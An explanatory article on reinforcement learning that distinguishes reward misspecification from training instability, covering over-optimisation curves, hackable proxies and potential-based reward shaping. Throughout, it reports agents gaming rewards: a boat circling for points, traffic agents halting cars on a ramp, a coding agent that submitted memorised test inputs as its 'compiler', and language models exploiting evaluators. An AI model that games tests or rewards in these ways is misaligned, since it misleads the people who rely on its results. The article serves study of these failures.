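# Reward misspecification and training instability in reinforcement learning agents

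## What is a reinforcement learning agent, and in what two ways can its training fail?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to take high-reward actions more often. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and the method is now a standard stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

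The agent learns only from the reward, without being shown the right action, so its training can fail in two ways. The reward may measure the wrong thing, in which case the agent can collect a lot of it and still do a bad job. Or the learning itself may break down, and then even a perfect reward will produce a poor agent. The two failures can look identical from the outside, but they need different fixes.

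### The loop of state, action and reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the loop with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. At first, the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. After each action, the room warms or cools, the agent receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly. Over many rounds, the agent learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

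This reward leaves out the heating bill. If the owner cares about the bill, there are two different rewards. The true reward is what the owner wants, which is comfort at a tolerable price. The proxy reward is the measurable stand-in that the agent receives.

An action may pay off only much later, so the agent's target is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

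G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

The value function, V(s), is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from state s. The agent improves the estimate by checking it against what happens one step later. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

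δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the agent values its present state at 4, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state that it values at 5. With γ at 0.9 the error is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. The present state was better than the estimate implied, and a learning rate of 0.1 would move the estimate from 4 to 4.15. Most of the evidence for that correction is the 5, which is itself only an estimate. Updating one guess towards another in this way is bootstrapping. It saves the agent from waiting for the final outcome, and it also lets errors feed on themselves.

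### Learning values and adjusting the policy

One family of methods learns values and reads the policy off them. Q-learning, the best-known member, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket is a temporal-difference error again. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest Q. It must also try others now and then, or it will never learn what they are worth, and a common recipe is to act at random some fixed fraction of the time.

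Policy-gradient methods skip the detour and change the action probabilities directly. The agent acts, sees how things turned out, and makes the action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better the action did than the average alternative: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If a state is worth 5 on average and one action there yields 7, its advantage is +2. Averaged over many trials, the update to the policy π follows

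A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where the second factor is the direction of change that makes action a more probable. Subtracting the average matters more than it may seem to. If two actions earn 101 and 99, raw rewards would push both of them up hard, and chance would largely decide which rose further in a short run. Measured from a baseline of 100, they get +1 and −1. The expected direction of learning is the same in either case, but the noise is far smaller.

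Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. However, their noisy estimates can make them slow. When Q-learning uses a neural network instead of an exact table of values, its estimates may grow without bound even if the reward is correct. Many practical systems combine the two approaches, using a policy to choose actions and a value function to supply the baseline.

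Two further quantities describe what training does to a policy. Entropy measures how spread out its choices are:

H = −Σ p log p

With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99-to-1 split has about 0.08, and a policy that always does the same thing has zero. An agent near zero has more or less stopped experimenting. KL divergence measures how far one distribution P has moved from another, Q:

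KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

If training shifts a policy from 50–50 to 90–10, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.53 bits. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero.

### Language models as agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so it is already a policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. Trainers usually reward an answer as a whole, and Lambert describes the standard arrangement as a single step with one prompt, one answer, one reward and no discounting.

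The reward has two main sources: reward models and programs. A reward model is a separate network that learns from human or AI judgements, typically of which of two answers is better, and then scores new answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT largely followed, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that came after. A program computes a verifiable reward, for example by running a unit test or comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code but are of little use for judging an essay.

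Trainers who use a reward model generally add a penalty for straying. They maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained policy‖original policy)

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a proxy, and its scores become less trustworthy as the answers grow less like those it learned from. It guards against over-optimisation, that is, training past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the true reward. Many teams that train on verifiable rewards now leave the penalty out. Lambert's explanation is that such rewards are less prone to over-optimisation and that longer training runs benefit from the freedom to explore.

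Policy-gradient methods have an advantage because a language model is already a policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that value-based methods need extra design work to work with language models. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value function alongside the model and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. With a limit of 20%, for example, PPO stops pushing up the probability of an answer that did well once it has risen from 0.10 to above 0.12.

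Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the limit and drops the value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its standing within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so rare successes on hard problems count heavily. If all eight are correct or all eight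 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Many teams therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Some also skip the division by the standard deviation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a variant of this kind, which would give each correct answer in the first example an advantage of +0.75.

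### Is the reward right, and is the learning stable?

For the first of these questions, the same paper uses R⋆ for the true reward and R for the proxy. The designers want a policy with a high expected R⋆, but the training algorithm can only raise the expected R. Reward misspecification is a gap between R⋆ and R that exists in the reward as written, before training begins. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises R while doing poorly on R⋆. Murphy illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's imaginary agent, which turns the world into a paper-clip factory because its user rewarded paper clips and forgot to specify anything else.

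Training instability is a failure in the process that is supposed to raise R. The agent's estimates or behaviour diverge, oscillate or suddenly degrade, whether or not R is well specified. An abrupt and lasting loss of performance or variety is called a collapse, and is familiar in language-model training. Lambert calls stability the factor that has limited the adoption of reinforcement learning for its entire existence. Learning can also fail without oscillating, by settling on a poor policy and staying there, which is still a fault in the learning rather than the reward.

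A reward can be right or wrong, and an agent can succeed or fail at learning from it, so there are four combinations. A small grid can show how easily an observer can confuse them.

### The pit in the grid

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a classroom tool in which a Q-learning agent moves around a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of +10 for reaching the opposite corner. Entering either of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode, and any other move gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. The grid is small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy exactly, so Jueng could compare it with what the agent learned.

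These rewards are right for the task, and training with them succeeds. After 50,000 episodes, the agent's preferred action was optimal in 98.5% of the cells, averaged over ten runs, and the exceptions were in corners it seldom visited. Learning can still fail under the same reward. With the discount factor set to 0, the value of the goal never spreads back to the cells before it, and the agent never solves the task. Its final score was −6.1, out of a possible 9.3.

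Jueng then edited the reward for falling into a pit.

| Pit reward | Best policy from the start | Value of that policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Eight steps to the goal | 6.38 | Go to the goal |
| +5 | Eight steps to the goal | 6.38 | Go to a pit (10 runs of 10) |
| +20 | Four steps to a pit | 16.86 | Go to a pit (10 runs of 10) |

The goal's +10 reward arrives on the eighth step, after seven discounts, so its discounted value at the start is 6.98. Step penalties reduce the return to 6.38. A pit is only four steps away. With a pit reward of +5, the return from entering it is 4.29 minus 0.29 in step penalties, or 4.00, so the goal is still the better destination. With a pit reward of +20, the return is 16.86 and the pit is better. The two returns are equal when the pit reward is 7.774.

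At +5, the agent fails to maximise even the reward it was given. The pit is close and ends the episode. After a few falls, the corrections spread its +5 back along the route, so the agent comes to prefer actions that lead there, and the episode ends before it can find the goal. In Jueng's runs, every training episode ended in a pit. A reward of +5 for a fall is also a misspecification, since the designer wants no falls at all, but it would do no harm to an agent that found the best policy. At +20, the agent does find the policy that maximises the reward as written, so the fault is in the reward rather than the learning.

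In both cases the agent walks into a pit, so behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking. The +5 agent needs more exploration, but the +20 agent needs a different reward, because more exploration would only strengthen its preference for the pit. The exact solution settled the diagnosis, but one is hardly ever available outside toy problems.

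### How often each failure occurs

In larger tasks, researchers can rely only on two curves, the reward the agent collects during training and its success rate at the real task. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined such curves in *Causal Reward World Models* for rewards that language models had written, using 20 tasks for simulated robot hands.

In one task the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the written reward included a term for how far open the scissors were. The agent collected reward by holding them slightly open and never completed the task. As with the +20 pit, the agent learned successfully from a wrong reward. In another task the hands had to lift a pot, and the language model had added a reasonable-sounding term for the pot's upward speed. The speed of a pot in a fumbling grip changes erratically, so the term added noise that hid the useful signal, and the agent learned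 nothing. Here the badly chosen reward helped cause the learning itself to fail.

Yang and colleagues counted both outcomes for Eureka and URDP, two systems that generate reward functions and revise them after trial runs. For Eureka, 21.2% of the reward functions gave no useful learning signal, so reward and success both stayed near zero. Agents gamed another 10.4%, collecting high reward while failing the task. For URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. The paper calls the lack of signal "optimization collapse", but it differs from the collapse described above because reward never rises in the first place. The paper also promotes a rival method. Its counts cover reward functions as generated, and both systems later revise poor ones, so the rates probably overstate how often a finished skill fails.

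On these numbers, an agent trained on a machine-written reward is at least twice as likely to learn nothing as to learn the wrong thing. But this comparison makes the rewards look less prone to gaming than they are, because an agent cannot game a reward from which it has learned nothing, whatever flaws that reward contains. Agents gamed about 13% of the Eureka rewards that did give a signal. With a better learning algorithm, they would probably learn working skills from some of the rewards that gave no signal and game others.

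## When does a higher measured reward mean a worse outcome?

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the track and never finished the race.

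The learning worked as it should. Circling scored more than finishing the course could, so the agent had found a better policy for the reward as written, like the agent in the grid when a pit gave a reward of +20. OpenAI had assumed that a high score meant good racing, which was probably true for people trying to win, but the assumption failed once an agent pursued the score alone. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

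A reward for progress along the course might have fixed the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards of this kind from flawed environments, in which the reward is reasonable but a bug or a missing rule lets the agent skip the task. When the environment is flawed, engineers usually have to repair it. The boundary is blurred because the reward and the environment together define the task.

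Goodhart's law leaves open which measures will fail, and how much training it takes before they do.

### Which proxies can an agent hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

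where J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot can't partly clean a room. Leaving out the kitchen gives some outcomes the same reward even though the owner prefers one to the other, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

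The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a higher proxy return can mean a lower true return in every finite environment where all stochastic policies are available. A proxy is unhackable, meaning that this cannot happen, only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. To see why, suppose an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. As the weight on the best policy rises from 0% to 100%, both returns rise steadily from lowest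 to highest. If another policy has the proxy return of the 60% mixture and the true return of the 40% mixture, the 50% mixture has a higher true return than that policy but a lower proxy return. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case the rankings are identical.

Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that a finite set of policies nearly always allows a useful unhackable proxy, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected the exact condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The counts of two policies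 always lie on one line, and if the owner prefers one of the two, a proxy can only give the same order, reverse it or rank the two equally.

A language model samples its tokens at random, so the strict result applies to it, and in practice any reward model is hackable. But a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking, because the definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so would count against its proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. Experiments are needed to determine whether training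 produces such a policy.

### The over-optimisation curve

Testing this with human judges is expensive, because they would have to judge the model's answers repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

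The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The constant α sets how much the model gains early on, and β sets how quickly further movement stops paying. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

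| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = 1, so the curve peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4. The reward returns to its starting level when log d = 2, at a divergence of about 55. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, and the reward stays within 10% of its maximum at divergences between 4 and 16.

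Larger reward models left α almost unchanged and lowered β. In the example, lowering β to 0.4 would raise the peak to 1.79 and move it out to a divergence of 20.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method was d(α − βd). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method doesn't show what is safe for the other.

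Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to make the true reward fall as the proxy rises. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy will then have an expected true reward 2 above average. Half of the gain in the proxy is noise, but the true reward still rises. For it to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about extreme answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

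*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses a misspecified reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the spurious feature is length. A short answer with an acceptability of 1 and a length score of 0 receives a reward of 0.6. A padded answer with an acceptability of 0.5 and a length score of 1 receives 0.7, so training favours the padded answer, which is less acceptable.

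Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same equation fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward, but that a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persisting across reward-model training, direct methods and the selection of answers after training.

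Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward they could reach grew with √log M, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. Log M fit equally well for that proxy, so the slow growth is more certain than the square root.

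The theory of Aouad and colleagues also indicates when to stop optimizing. The useful KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as much data raises it by about 2.3 nats. But they selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses divergence very differently, so the 2.3-nat figure needs testing before anyone applies it there. They also did not use human judgements, and an experiment with a gold model cannot detect that model's errors.

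### Why the true reward turns down

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to one kind of system. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason for such a curve that applies in any finite environment. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the matching reward. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, each reward function is an arrow, and the return grows as the point moves in the arrow's direction. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random.

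Training on the proxy moves the point in the direction of the proxy's arrow. If that arrow is less than 90° from the true reward's arrow, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose a kitchen robot has three minutes, and takes two minutes to wash a plate and one to rinse one. Its owner wants washed plates, so the true reward counts only those, but the proxy reward gives 1 for every plate washed or rinsed. The robot starts idle, and training increases washing and rinsing equally until it fills the three minutes by washing one plate and rinsing one. The proxy reward is then 2 and the true reward is 1. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot washes less, because it can rinse two plates in the time it takes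 to wash one. It ends up rinsing three plates and washing none, for a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0. If the proxy had given only 0.25 for a rinse, rinsing two plates would have earned less than washing one, and the robot would have learned to wash more. The smaller the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the less likely the true reward is to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

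gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

In the kitchen example, the arrows are 45° apart and the proxy's arrow has a length of 1.41, so the threshold is 1. While time remains, each unit of movement gains 1.41. Once the robot has to trade washing for rinsing, the gain drops to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at one plate washed and one rinsed, where the true reward is highest.

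Tests of the stopping rule used small grids, trees and randomly generated environments of up to 512 states, with proxies that blended the true reward with a second random one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how the rewards were drawn and does not predict how often this happens in practical tasks. With the rule, the true reward never fell, but on average 10% to 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment, because training has to stop as soon as any true reward within angle θ of the proxy might fall. The guarantee does not hold if the real angle is larger than θ, and the rule needs visit counts, which are hard to calculate for a large system.

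### When staying close is not enough

Language-model trainers more often use a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can also fail outright. They treated the proxy as the true reward plus an error and asked how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. It shrinks at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of stock market gains and losses.

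Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³. The original model then writes an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A new policy could write such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, while its divergence from the original model would be only about 0.15 nats. If it instead wrote answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 tries, the gain would still be at least 10 and the divergence would fall to about 0.0003 nats. A stronger penalty on divergence doesn't prevent this, because rarer and larger errors can give the same gain with even less divergence. The new policy's answers are on average no better than the original model's. If the chance of a large error shrank exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, either policy would diverge from the original model by about 10 nats.

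Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by about 0.02.

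Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which is surprising if real reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Padding fits the first explanation because the extra words raise the error and lower the quality. Light tails therefore don't guarantee safety. With heavy tails, bad policies exist close to the original model, but training may not find them. A reward that is always 0 or 1, such as the result of a unit test, is bounded, so it avoids the heavy-tailed failure, but it can still accept a bad answer.

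### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic attempt to find out when a higher measured reward means a worse outcome. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the agents more capable in four ways.

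| What they increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | All four environments | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations | COVID-19 | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

For four of the five proxies that went wrong, the true reward fell suddenly. In one traffic task, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other traffic. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway sped up, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The results for smaller networks gave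 little warning of this change. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, so a good correlation did not protect against such failures either.

Some of these "true" rewards are debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the treatment cost more. Many patients would disagree with that judgment. The traffic result is less open to this objection.

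The other four proxies show that greater capability does not always lead to more exploitation. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying in the air while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug in the environment that held the plane still at the start of the level. Gao and colleagues also found no extra over-optimisation when they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, although they tried only those two sizes.

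More recent evidence appears to point the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that used the same features together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but those that scored higher on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. One agent plainly hacked the tests by submitting a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its "compiler". But a weak model that builds each feature honestly and can't make them work together has the same kind of gap, so part of the trend may reflect poor programming.

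The two sets of results differ because the policy that earns the most proxy reward is different in each. A more capable agent can find and carry out more policies. Better learning would have kept the agent in the grid out of the +5 pit but not the +20 pit, which gave more reward than the goal. Holding cars on the ramp also earned more reward than any intended way of merging them, so larger networks produced worse outcomes. In *SpecBench*, a program written without cheating passes every visible test, so cheating earns no extra reward and a skilled agent has less need to cheat.

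Task difficulty also matters, because an agent that cannot do the task honestly can only take the shortcut. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length, though with wide scatter. Giving the agents more attempts to revise their code did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. More skill and more optimisation can therefore have opposite effects, even though Pan and colleagues treat both as greater capability in their experiments.

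Training affects whether a model uses the shortcuts it can find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The review calls this comparison suggestive. It does not infer a general effect of model size from hacking rates across different models, because they also differ in training, prompts and tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) did find a threshold of scale in one coding environment, where models hacked visibly only once they could also show, when questioned directly, that they understood how to exploit the evaluator. Even then, safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking.

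*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments and found that the frequency of hacking depended strongly on how often the reward arrived and how well it matched the true objective.

The strongest case for worrying about capability is theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which pursuing a fixed, misspecified goal provably leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right amount of capability produces valuable results. This resembles the over-optimisation curve, with capability in place of KL divergence. The argument assumes that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward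 hacking are benign and that designers can typically correct the objective, as OpenAI could have done after seeing the boat drive in circles.

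## Which extra rewards can be added without changing the task?

An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal learns nothing from the reward until it first gets there. If success takes one exact sequence of 20 moves, with four choices at each, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Every other attempt earns 0, so the agent can't tell which ones came closer. Language models trained with GRPO have the same problem on hard questions, because they learn nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

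Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can make the goal much easier to find. But the agent learns to increase its total reward, and the policy with the highest total may never reach the goal.

### The bicycle and the loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In one version, the agent received a bonus for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. The agent earned the bonus on the part of each circle that brought it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest, so it could keep earning bonuses without ever reaching the goal.

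Two places, A and B, are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, moving from A to B earns a bonus of 1, and moving back earns nothing. An agent that starts at A and goes back and forth forever collects

1 + 0 + 0.9² + 0 + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Even if the agent could finish the task at once for a reward of 5, it would do better to take another lap first. One lap followed by the finish is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, and the agent faces the same comparison after every lap, so it never finishes.

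The obvious repair is to add a penalty of 1 for the return trip, and it nearly works. The penalty arrives one step after the bonus, when it counts for only 0.9, so the first lap still earns a net reward of 0.1 and endless laps are worth 0.53. The agent would still do better to finish if finishing is worth 5, but not if it is worth 0.5.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves no such profit. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

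F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the best policies with the bonus are exactly the best policies without it. (Some theories of animal learning also define reward as a difference between two states, namely the drop in an unmet need.)

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path. Over three steps, their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

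The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This sum telescopes, leaving only the two end terms. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

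In the loop, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 after one step of discounting. A lap therefore totals 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the agent does better to take the reward of 5. If it starts at B, endless laps total −1 and finishing at once gives 5 − 1 = 4. Both totals are Φ(B) = 1 lower than they would be without the added reward, so finishing is still better by 5.

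The agent still gets an immediate 0.9 for stepping from A to B, which guides it. Single steps of a loop can earn shaping reward, but an agent cannot raise its total by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all.

Potential-based shaping also passes Skalse and colleagues' strict test for an unhackable proxy. It adds the same constant to every return, so the ranking of all policies is the same as under the original reward.

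Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other bonus is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments. For example, the original bonus of 1 for reaching B would do no harm if the finish were worth 6. Later researchers have found wider families of safe bonuses by adding assumptions. One method that Bahrpeyma reviews handles curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. It gives the bonus immediately, then subtracts it before the episode ends, increasing the deduction to offset discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, three steps later.

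### The potential as a first guess

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent will take to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for Q-learning, a potential has the same effect as a set of starting Q-value estimates.

Compare two agents in the A–B loop. One receives the bonus and starts with every Q estimate at 0. The other receives no bonus but starts each estimate at the potential of its state. On the first trip from A to B, the temporal-difference errors are

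with the bonus: 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.9

without it: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

As long as the two agents have the same experiences, their errors stay equal, so their estimates differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so any agent that chooses by comparing estimates, as nearly all do, will behave identically in the two cases.

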